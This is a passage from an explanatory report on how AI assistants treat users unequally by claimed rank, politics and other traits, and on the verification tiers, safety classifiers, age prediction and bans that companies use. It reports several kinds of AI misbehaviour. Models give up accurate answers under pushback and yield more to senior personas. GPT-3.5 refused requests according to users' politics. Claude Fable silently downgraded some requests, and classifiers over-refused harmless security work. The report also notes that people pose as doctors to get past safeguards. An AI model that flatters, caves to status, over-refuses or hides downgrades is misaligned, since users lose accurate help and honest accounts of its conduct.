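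These results conflict with the audit by Kearney and colleagues, which used real earlier conversations as the signal and found a gap of at most a few hundred dollars in women's favour. The studies used different models, but the strength of the signal probably explains much of the difference in the size of the gap. A profile with a first name, a job title and family details is closer to the explicit cues that Born and colleagues used than to a single old chat. The salary gap for a remembered user could therefore be closer to thousands of dollars than to hundreds, although none of these studies tested an assistant with memories of a real person.

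## How claimed rank and affiliation change what a model believes and refuses

An assistant must decide whether to change an answer that a user disputes and whether to help with a request that might be dangerous. Both decisions depend on how far it trusts the user, and a claim to be a judge, a doctor or a conservative could affect that trust. An assistant that consistently trusted high-status people more would be ranking its users.

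Users can get a model to back down without claiming any status. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The question is therefore whether claiming rank makes models give way more often.

### The judge and the lawyer

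In August 2026, Chinese media reported that AI had learned to favor people with higher status. According to Sina's *北卡罗来纳大学教堂山分校最新研究实锤AI学会“势利眼”* (2026), researchers at the University of North Carolina found that users claiming to be judges could persuade Alibaba's Qwen model to correct a mistake 31% of the time, compared with 25% for users claiming to be lawyers.

The figures come from *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026). Language models played both sides of each conversation, so no user claimed to be a judge. The conversations covered 14 pairs of senior and junior roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or justice and lawyer. The 31% and 25% are Qwen's overall results for senior and junior persuaders, but the news reports seem to have attached them to one pair, perhaps because the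 paper's abstract gives it as an example. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* says the paper was published in a conference's proceedings on 5 July, although Sina wrote that the full paper was not yet public.

In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind, for example by arguing that nuclear power is safe when the other believed it wasn't. The opening lines came from an existing collection of persuasive dialogues, and the models continued from there. The researchers ran the test with the senior character as the persuader, then with the junior one. In a second test, one character asked the other for something a model should refuse, sometimes as mild as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time. The table shows the persuader's or requester's success rate in per cent.

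| Model | Persuasion, junior | Persuasion, senior | Harmful request, junior | Harmful request, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Senior characters did better in every comparison, but by at most 6.4 percentage points. The exact gaps are uncertain because a separate comparison of model sizes in the same paper gives Qwen's persuasion rates as 23.4% and 28.1%, a gap of 4.7 points instead of 5.9.

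The implications for a person using an assistant are unclear. The listener in these conversations was playing a subordinate, and a model that plays a teacher realistically will sometimes defer to the principal. An assistant answering a stranger isn't playing a subordinate. The gap may instead arise because the model playing the senior character argued more forcefully. When playing senior roles, the GPT models said "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders tend to. Being more easily persuaded by someone of higher rank can also be reasonable, because rank tends to come with expertise. A head chef, for example, usually knows more about cooking than a sous chef.

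The persuasion gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 6.1 points to 1.6 between the two sizes of Llama and from 4.7 to 1.8 between two sizes of Qwen. Training on people's preferences between answers made little difference in the two model families where Vijjini and colleagues could compare versions before and after it. They conclude that the effect comes mainly from the original training text and the conversation itself. OpenAI, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning sharply reduced gender stereotypes, so one kind of training may not fix both problems.

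The researchers also told the models to show no authority bias. GPT-5's persuasion rates fell to 1.6% for junior persuaders and 1.8% for senior ones. The gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2, but GPT-5 had become almost impossible to persuade, and senior persuaders were still about 13% more likely to succeed than junior ones, compared with 16% before. An assistant that behaved like this would treat users more equally mostly by ignoring them, including those who were right. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen still had gaps of 4.9 and 4.4 points after the same instruction.

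A counterfactual audit of claimed rank would be a more direct test. It could use the prompt format from *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which combines a multiple-choice question on law or philosophy with a user profile and a wrong answer that the user "strongly" believes. An auditor could put "judge" or "lawyer" in the profile and count how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

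### Refusals by politics and football team

Affiliation had a much larger effect on refusals in an older study. In June 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra, in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then available free in ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with an invented user introducing themselves, for example as Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest. The user then asked for a political argument or for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. GPT-4o classified the replies, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

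These are the refusal rates for political requests, in per cent:

| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative request | 44 | 76 |
| Liberal request | 68 | 40 |

GPT-3.5 refused far less often when asked to argue for a position the user probably already held. A liberal student preparing to argue the conservative side of a debate would have had more trouble getting help than a conservative classmate. Averaged over requests for liberal and conservative arguments, however, the refusal rate was similar for both groups, at 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so the model treated them very differently without implicitly ranking one above the other. Users' stated politics made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for restricted information.

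GPT-3.5 also seemed to guess at users' politics. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing which requests the model refused for a given group with which it refused for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

guardrail conservatism = correlation with refusals for conservatives − correlation with refusals for liberals

A higher score means the model treated the group more like conservatives. Men scored higher than women, older users higher than younger ones, and White users higher than Black users, in line with American voting patterns. Fans of American football teams with more conservative supporters also tended to score higher (correlation 0.42), so a remark about football could act as a proxy for politics.

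The study's title comes from the Los Angeles Chargers, whose fans GPT-3.5 refused most often in every category. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, it refused them 5% more on restricted information, 7% more on conservative requests and 10% more on liberal ones. This is probably the weakest result in the paper. Some team has to come last, and the study represented each team with only five biographies, which GPT-3.5 itself had written. The consistency across categories adds little evidence, because the study used the same biographies throughout and any oddity in them would affect every category.

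The same problem affects some of the demographic results. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often when the user was a woman than a man, and more often when the user was Asian American than from another ethnic group. But refusals of these requests also differed significantly between sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent bias may come from details in particular biographies. The political results are more reliable, since they did not vary significantly between sets.

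Users aged 55 to 64 got restricted information more often than either younger group. There was no significant difference between teenagers and people aged 35 to 44, so the age result does not look like child protection.

All these rates are higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused to some users and granted to others. They also warned that later versions might behave differently. The later audits that counted refusals by education, nationality and other traits did not repeat the tests of politics or football.

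### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec has a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as covering the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

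Authority in this system depends on a person's role in the conversation, not their position in society. A judge and a lawyer who open ChatGPT are both users, so the judge's instructions carry no more weight than the lawyer's. This rule determines whose instructions count, but not whose factual claims a model should believe.

The new version also has a section on using memories and other context. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model should not use information about someone just because it is available, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. An agent would break that rule if it recommended expensive flights to a wealthy user who had asked for the cheapest.

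The rule closest to fairness is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This protects users from getting a worse answer than a stranger would. It doesn't require equal treatment, because an assistant could give everyone at least the standard answer and still give judges something better. Cornelißen also notes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

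Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a somewhat different approach. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. By default, Claude should treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Because Claude usually can't check who someone is, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for the whole group. Claude should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The constitution also includes fairness among the values Claude should weigh.

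On this approach, a title matters only if it changes who is likely to be in the group. The constitution gives the example of a user asking about maximum medication doses. Good evidence that the user is a doctor can justify more latitude, although people also pose as doctors to get around safeguards.

### A doctor asking about doses, a judge asking about chemistry

A claimed profession is evidence if it makes the user more likely to be right or the request more likely to be legitimate. If the title would influence the assistant just as much on an unrelated subject, the assistant is deferring to status rather than weighing evidence.

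Suppose an assistant gives a maximum dose that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the user disputes it. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of an error:

new odds = old odds × (share of wrong answers such users dispute ÷ share of right answers such users dispute)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant's answer about a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone disputes it. If members of the public dispute 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a dispute from one of them raises that chance to 25%. If doctors dispute 60% of wrong answers and only 4% of right ones, a doctor's dispute raises it to about 63%. If only half of the people who say they are doctors really are, and the rest dispute answers as often as the public does, a dispute from someone who claims to be a doctor raises it to about 42%. An unverified claim can therefore deserve some weight, and at 42% the assistant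 should check the dose again before either giving way or insisting.

A judge who disputes a point of chemistry is in the same position as any other member of the public, so the figure stays at 25%. A laboratory technician should get more credence than the judge, despite having less social status. An auditor could separate the two explanations by having a judge, a technician and an anonymous user dispute the same answers in chemistry and in law. A model that yields more to each professional only in their own field is probably weighing expertise, while one that yields more to the judge in both fields is probably deferring to rank.

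Sensitive requests are harder because people have a reason to lie. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a dangerous dose, and 100 of them mean harm. At first, 30% of the honest people say they are doctors, but only 3% of the harmful ones do. Of the 2,973 people who make the claim, 3 mean harm, or 0.1%, compared with 1% of everyone who asks. Then word spreads that the claim works, and all 100 harmful people start making it. Now 100 of the 3,070 people who claim to be doctors mean harm, or 3.3%, so they are more likely to mean harm than the average person who asks. Li and colleagues raised a similar concern that people could pose as a more trusted kind of user to exploit the biases the researchers had found.

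An assistant can answer many questions about doses without knowing the user's title. A worried parent needs to know the maximum dose of a common painkiller as much as a doctor does, and refusing to tell the parent because they have no medical degree would protect nobody, since the dose is printed on the packet. The assistant can still tailor its answer by giving the doctor more clinical detail.

A judge can also have a good reason to ask about chemistry, such as a drugs trial. That makes the request more likely to be legitimate, though it doesn't make the judge's knowledge of chemistry more reliable. It would justify explaining how a laboratory identifies a drug or what the seized equipment is for, but not providing a working recipe, because the judge doesn't need one to try the case and anyone could claim to be a judge to get one. A title that the company has verified is much harder to fake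 than one typed into a chat, so it can justify more trust.

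## Access levels that companies assign to users

A company that wants better evidence than a user's own claims has to check for itself and record the result as an access level, a set of permissions or restrictions attached to the user's account. Unlike an implicit ranking, an access level is deliberate, and the company usually publishes at least some of the rules behind it.

OpenAI and Anthropic give verified security researchers more help with work that resembles hacking, so that rules aimed at attackers don't hold back people who defend computer systems. Both companies also restrict accounts whose activity looks dangerous. OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 so it can shield them from sensitive content. Paid plans offer more capable models or higher usage limits, and the fees help cover the cost of running the models.

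### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

AI companies often can't tell a defender from an attacker by reading the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer trying to fix a product or someone trying to break into it. Refusing everyone who asks this leaves the product insecure, but helping everyone may help the attacker. Checking who is asking adds information that the request doesn't contain.

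OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity on its scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack and described the restrictions as a precaution. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models.

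OpenAI's best argument for treating defenders differently is that attackers will soon have capable models whatever OpenAI does, because other developers will release them, some as open-weight models. If OpenAI restricted everyone equally, it would mostly restrict the people who follow rules. Giving defenders its best models early lets them find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In May it launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products with three levels of model access, according to CyberScoop. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding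 Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception.

### Joining Daybreak and what approval unlocks

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. It first set a deadline of 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. The requirement is sensible because a thief who took over an approved account would also get its permissions.

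Companies and governments apply separately and may have to describe their security work and show that they can do it. An administrator then decides which staff or projects get access. Everyone must use the access only on systems they own or have permission to test, and nobody may pass it on to customers.

Most of these conditions fit the promise of objective criteria. But OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about how useful someone is. This criterion could favour a large company over an equally skilled and honest hobbyist.

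The table shows what each tier offered in November 2026.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
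| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue access has to use an older model to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users as well.

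The tiers adjust two layers of protection. Classifiers outside the model can block requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. Blue relaxes the classifiers, while Red also gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the tiers with requests about advanced techniques, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test left out everyday defensive work, where Blue should help more, but for the most dangerous requests nearly all the extra permission comes with Red.

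### Flagged requests and accounts

When a classifier flags one request, the user's other requests may also be affected. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how, early in 2026, OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests in its programming tool Codex to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything the account sent until the user qualified for Trusted Access or the restriction ended. Codex displayed a notice when this happened, but a flagged programmer still got the weaker model for work unrelated to security.

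OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, introduced in mid-2026, are milder. An additional automated check delays the answer, then either releases or withholds it. The user can wait or choose a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says that seeing a notice does not by itself mean it has decided the user broke the rules.

If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may run the extra check on all of its requests, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. A researcher who has spent the week studying malware might therefore wait longer for an answer to an unrelated question. Activity in Codex can also trigger checks in ChatGPT, and new flags extend the period of checking. Looking at the whole account has a safety benefit, since an attack can consist of many requests that seem harmless individually, but this is a better reason to check related requests than unrelated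 ones.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds products on OpenAI's models can temporarily lose access to the ones OpenAI considers most dangerous if its traffic looks suspicious. If the business sends a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, the whole organisation may lose access, which also cuts off users who did nothing suspicious. The restriction lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support team lifts it sooner.

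### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic separates its customers by putting different safeguards on the same model. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They shared an underlying model and a price. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards. The current versions, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, also share an underlying model.

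The case for this split is strongest in biology. In Anthropic's tests, the model did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a more dangerous virus. If a single misuse could kill a great many people, blocking thousands of harmless questions may be worthwhile, especially when the people asking still get answers from a capable model. The alternative was to keep the model from the public altogether, as Anthropic had done with its predecessor in April.

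Most customers seem to lose little. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to the weaker model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But these averages understate the effect on biologists. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biology student lost much more than a lawyer did.

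Anthropic told users about these fallbacks but did not initially tell them about another. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed only in a 319-page safety document. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and promised a visible notice whenever a request is downgraded.

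Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if a leading lab wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic cited national security and its standard ban on using its models to build competing systems. The restriction may have a security benefit, but it needs closer scrutiny than the one on viruses because Anthropic gains from hindering competitors even if the danger is small.

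Security teams now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October, it has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants give details for verification, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. Life scientists have a separate programme. Anthropic also blocks some uses of its Opus and Sonnet models, such as writing ransomware, and applicants can't unlock these through the ordinary process.

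Some grounds for refusal have little to do with an applicant's conduct. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest defender in a country that raises them can do little about them. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so official status does not by itself determine an applicant's access level. It reviews new applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

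### The ban on abusing Claude

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The ban took effect on 12 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026).

According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic's new rule against abusing Claude covers only extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". It allows ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and testing. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the main sanction is that Claude can end the conversation. The new rule doesn't mention banning users, but Anthropic's general policy allows it to warn, limit, suspend or remove anyone it suspects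 of a violation.

The argument for the rule is that a model might be capable of being harmed, in which case cruelty could occur in an enormous number of conversations. Even if models can't be harmed, the rule restricts users very little, because they rarely need to be gratuitously cruel to a chatbot. The announcement still drew a backlash and a debate over user control and whether to treat software like a person.

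Purpose is hard to judge from text alone. Someone rehearsing a confrontation with a violent relative, for example, might look needlessly cruel if they never explain what they are doing. If Claude gets this wrong, ending the conversation does little damage, but suspending the account would be much worse, particularly for someone who relies on it for work. The rule is too recent for Anthropic's published enforcement figures to cover it.

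The same policy bars customers from using Claude to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. The rule covers customers' use of Claude, so it leaves open whether Anthropic's own enforcement records could amount to social scoring.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a classifier on ChatGPT's consumer plans to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses.

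If the classifier predicts that an eligible user is under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a version for teenagers. This version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting advice. OpenAI also uses the teenage version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. A prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and an updated prediction can move an account to the teenage version even if ChatGPT previously treated it as an adult's.

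There is a good case for predicting users' ages. Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer honestly, and demanding documents from everyone would burden every adult. With prediction, mainly the adults whom the system misclassifies have to provide them. When the prediction is uncertain, it makes sense to default to the teenage version, because an adult placed there by mistake temporarily loses some kinds of content, whereas a vulnerable child in the adult version could see depictions of self-harm.

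That choice inconveniences adults whose habits resemble a teenager's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adult subscribers have ended up in the teenage version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions about teenage subjects may be responsible. A secondary school teacher who plans lessons at midnight on a new account could match all three. The complaints show that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

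An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a teenager can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI then removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account. People who don't want to verify their age can keep using the teenage version.

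Some users resent having to prove their age to correct OpenAI's mistake. One wrote on Reddit that they would cancel their subscription rather than provide a selfie. In November, OpenAI warned that verification wasn't available for every account and that a fault was causing its mobile apps to offer it to people who could not use it.

### Paid plans

Charging for access is the simplest way to sort users. Large models are expensive to run, customers can see the price, and the company doesn't need to judge anyone's character. In October 2026, Anthropic required Pro subscribers to buy extra credits to use Mythos 5.1, while Max subscribers could use part of their weekly allowance.

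Payment is a greater concern when verification also depends on it. Individuals need a paid plan before either company will approve them for security work, so a skilled volunteer who can't afford one is excluded, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI partly offsets this by offering open-source projects free security scanning, which had reached more than 1,000 of them by April. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee Daybreak access.

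### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Mistaken flags are a known problem in cybersecurity. Vaughan found dozens of reported cases on the public page where developers discuss Codex. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for tracking code changes. Claude Code blocked it as an apparent violation of the usage policy.

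Even an accurate detector will produce many such cases if malicious users are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has a million users, of whom one in a thousand is malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

malicious users flagged = 1,000 × 90% = 900

other users flagged = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

share of flagged users who are malicious = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

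About 92% of the people the detector flags have done nothing wrong. But a flagged user is still over 80 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one, so a flag is a good reason to run another check before deciding whether to close the account.

Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the number of people wrongly flagged to 999, and 47% of flagged users would be malicious. A second check could also help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to words such as "exploit", they will tend to flag the same security researchers.

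The wrong flags are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose that 20,000 of the million users are honest security professionals, and that half of the 9,990 wrong flags fall on them. The detector would flag about 25% of these professionals and about 0.5% of other honest users. Verification programmes exist partly to help these professionals, so those who can't join one are wrongly flagged more often.

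The result is very different for age prediction because teenagers are much more common than attackers. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18 and a detector has the same accuracy as before. It would flag 90,000 minors and wrongly flag 9,000 adults, so 91% of flagged users would be minors. If the system applied the teenage version whenever it was unsure, and this raised the false positive rate to 10%, it would wrongly flag 90,000 adults and only half of flagged users would be minors. These rates are invented. OpenAI's announcement and help page don't give the real ones, and the help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

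Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 isn't an error rate either, because it is the share of all sessions that involved a fallback, whether or not they were harmless. But if 4% of sessions fell back and one session in a thousand was malicious, at most 2.5% of the sessions that fell back could have been malicious. Most of the rest might still have been technically correct detections, because Anthropic deliberately made detection cover most of biology and chemistry at launch, but those users would have got a weaker answer to an innocent question.

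### Appeals and lost access

An applicant whom OpenAI refuses access to Daybreak may never learn why. If an account is ineligible after verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy has some security value, since an explanation could help an impostor prepare a better application, but it also prevents an honest applicant from finding and correcting a mistake.

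In August 2026 some Daybreak Blue users lost access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user says they reapplied on the advice of support staff and then learned that the account was now ineligible. Support staff confirmed the fault but said they could not restore the earlier approval. Two other users in the discussion reported similar problems.

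These reports come from only a few users, but OpenAI confirms on its help page that it removed access from some people. It apologises but does not explain the fault. Some of the original approvals may have been invalid, which would have given OpenAI a reason to check those users again. But it did not guarantee that they would regain access, so people who had done nothing wrong could lose a tool they relied on and have no effective appeal.

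Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 398,000 appeals in the same half-year and overturned 42,000 bans, equivalent to about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans in that period.

Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which would make 11% too high an estimate for all bans, while 0.4% would be too low if some innocent people never appealed. The total also includes very different cases, since Anthropic bans accounts for repeated policy violations and for signing up from a country it doesn't serve.

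## Whether unequal treatment by assistants amounts to social scoring

The claim that assistants engage in social scoring combines several claims that are easier to judge separately:

1. Assistants classify users in ways that involve an evaluation of them.
2. The classification persists.
3. Some users get worse treatment because of it.
4. That treatment is unrelated to the setting the data came from, or is out of proportion to what the user did.
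5. The same thing happens on other services, so people can't escape by switching.

The first four resemble the conditions of the EU ban. The fifth explains much of the fear of social scoring, though it is not a legal requirement. A bad rating at one bank is a nuisance, but it can shape a person's life if every bank, landlord and employer consults it.

All five claims must be true of the same classification. It would be easy to describe a system that nobody runs by combining evidence of persistence from ChatGPT's memory, harm from an audit of Claude 3 Opus and sharing from a child safety database.

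### Evaluation without a score

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) describes scoring as turning people's activities into scores "that rate them above or below others". Some records that AI companies keep fit this description. A flag for suspicious security requests is a judgement about conduct, and ChatGPT's old "bad interaction quality" label may have been one too.

Most of the gaps in treatment that auditors have found involve no stored number or label. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from less educated foreign users without any such record. An obvious objection to calling this social scoring is that there is no score.

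The sociologists Fourcade and Healy offer a partial answer. In *Seeing like a market* (2017), they argue that companies increasingly sort people by their digital records, and that a good record works like capital, bringing better prices, better service and "kinder consideration". In *Tales of light and darkness* (2025), a reply to critics of their book *The Ordinal Society*, they add that such systems are decentralised, so no central office has to rank everyone.

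But a decentralised system can still consist of scores. Fourcade and Healy describe this capital as numerical and built up from a long history of recorded actions. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review of their book, likewise describes rank as based on measurements of what people do. Someone who gets a less thorough answer because of their spelling has no such history. The objection therefore seems right about one-off differences in answer quality, which are better described as discrimination or poor service.

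The lack of a record doesn't make gaps in answer quality less harmful, and in one way it makes them harder to fix. Since 1970, Americans have had a legal right to inspect their credit records and demand corrections, but a person who gets worse answers because of their dialect has no record to correct.

An evaluation can also harm people without ranking them low. Fourcade and Healy point out that companies may pay well for lists of people with gambling problems, whose vulnerability makes them valuable customers. *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* (Uğuz, 2026) makes a similar argument about companion chatbots. Lonely or grieving people may use them most, so a company that profits from engagement gains most from the users it is most likely to harm. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't show that any company deliberately identifies such users.

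### How long a judgement lasts

People usually keep their first name for life, but a model without memory forms no lasting judgement from it. The model responds to the name afresh in every conversation, and a later model may respond differently. Most audits tested this kind of response.

Memories and account flags are better examples of persistence. A saved memory can last until someone deletes it, but OpenAI's restrictions on flagged accounts tend to end sooner unless new flags extend them.

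OpenAI announced another rule of this kind on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will become more conservative about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. The word "recent" suggests that the effect wears off, but what a user writes in one conversation will still affect the answers in another.

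### Variation between models

Audits show that some users get worse answers, but the size and even the direction of the gap often depend on the model. Critics of the social scoring comparison can reasonably question whether there is a ranking at all, since different assistants favor different users.

Credit bureaus also give the same person different scores. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores from three bureaus that differed by at least 50 points. (Scores from FICO, the best-known American provider, run from 300 to 850.) They still treated the bureaus as scoring people, but concluded that many of the scores were arbitrary, which makes it harder for consumers to work out what lenders want. One homeowner reportedly lost 40 points after sensibly asking who owned his mortgage.

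The comparison is limited because all three credit bureaus were trying to predict roughly the same thing, whether people would repay their debts, while Llama and Qwen tended to favour opposite groups when giving legal information. This variation between models doesn't excuse a company whose own assistant treats some people badly, but it is evidence against the claim that assistants in general rank people in the same order. The main exception is education and command of standard English, where the audits' findings mostly agree.

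### When the data and the treatment belong together

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what makes treatment unrelated to the data it is based on. On her account, people who share information expect it to move in ways that suit the setting where they shared it, which doesn't necessarily mean keeping it secret. A patient with depression, for example, expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

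Citron and Pasquale describe a credit card company that rated customers as riskier if they had used their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. Marriage counselling may well predict missed payments, since divorce is expensive. But customers who paid for it were trying to save a marriage, and few would have expected their lender to count it against them.

All-purpose assistants make this problem harder because people use them for many parts of their lives. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, the policy researcher Miranda Bogen imagines someone who uses one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. She asks what would stop the assistant from using all of this information when the person wants career advice, or when their agent negotiates with a life insurer.

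On Nissenbaum's theory, the relevant contexts are things like medicine and work, and a single app can contain both, so a company can't defend a transfer between them by saying that the information never left its app. Some transfers are still acceptable under her theory. Someone who has mentioned a nut allergy will want the assistant to remember it when suggesting recipes.

Safety restrictions are easier to defend because they serve a specific purpose. OpenAI is working to apply its stricter limits on potentially dangerous information to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". Age is clearly relevant to how much an assistant should explain about weapons, so the treatment is related to the data it is based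 on.

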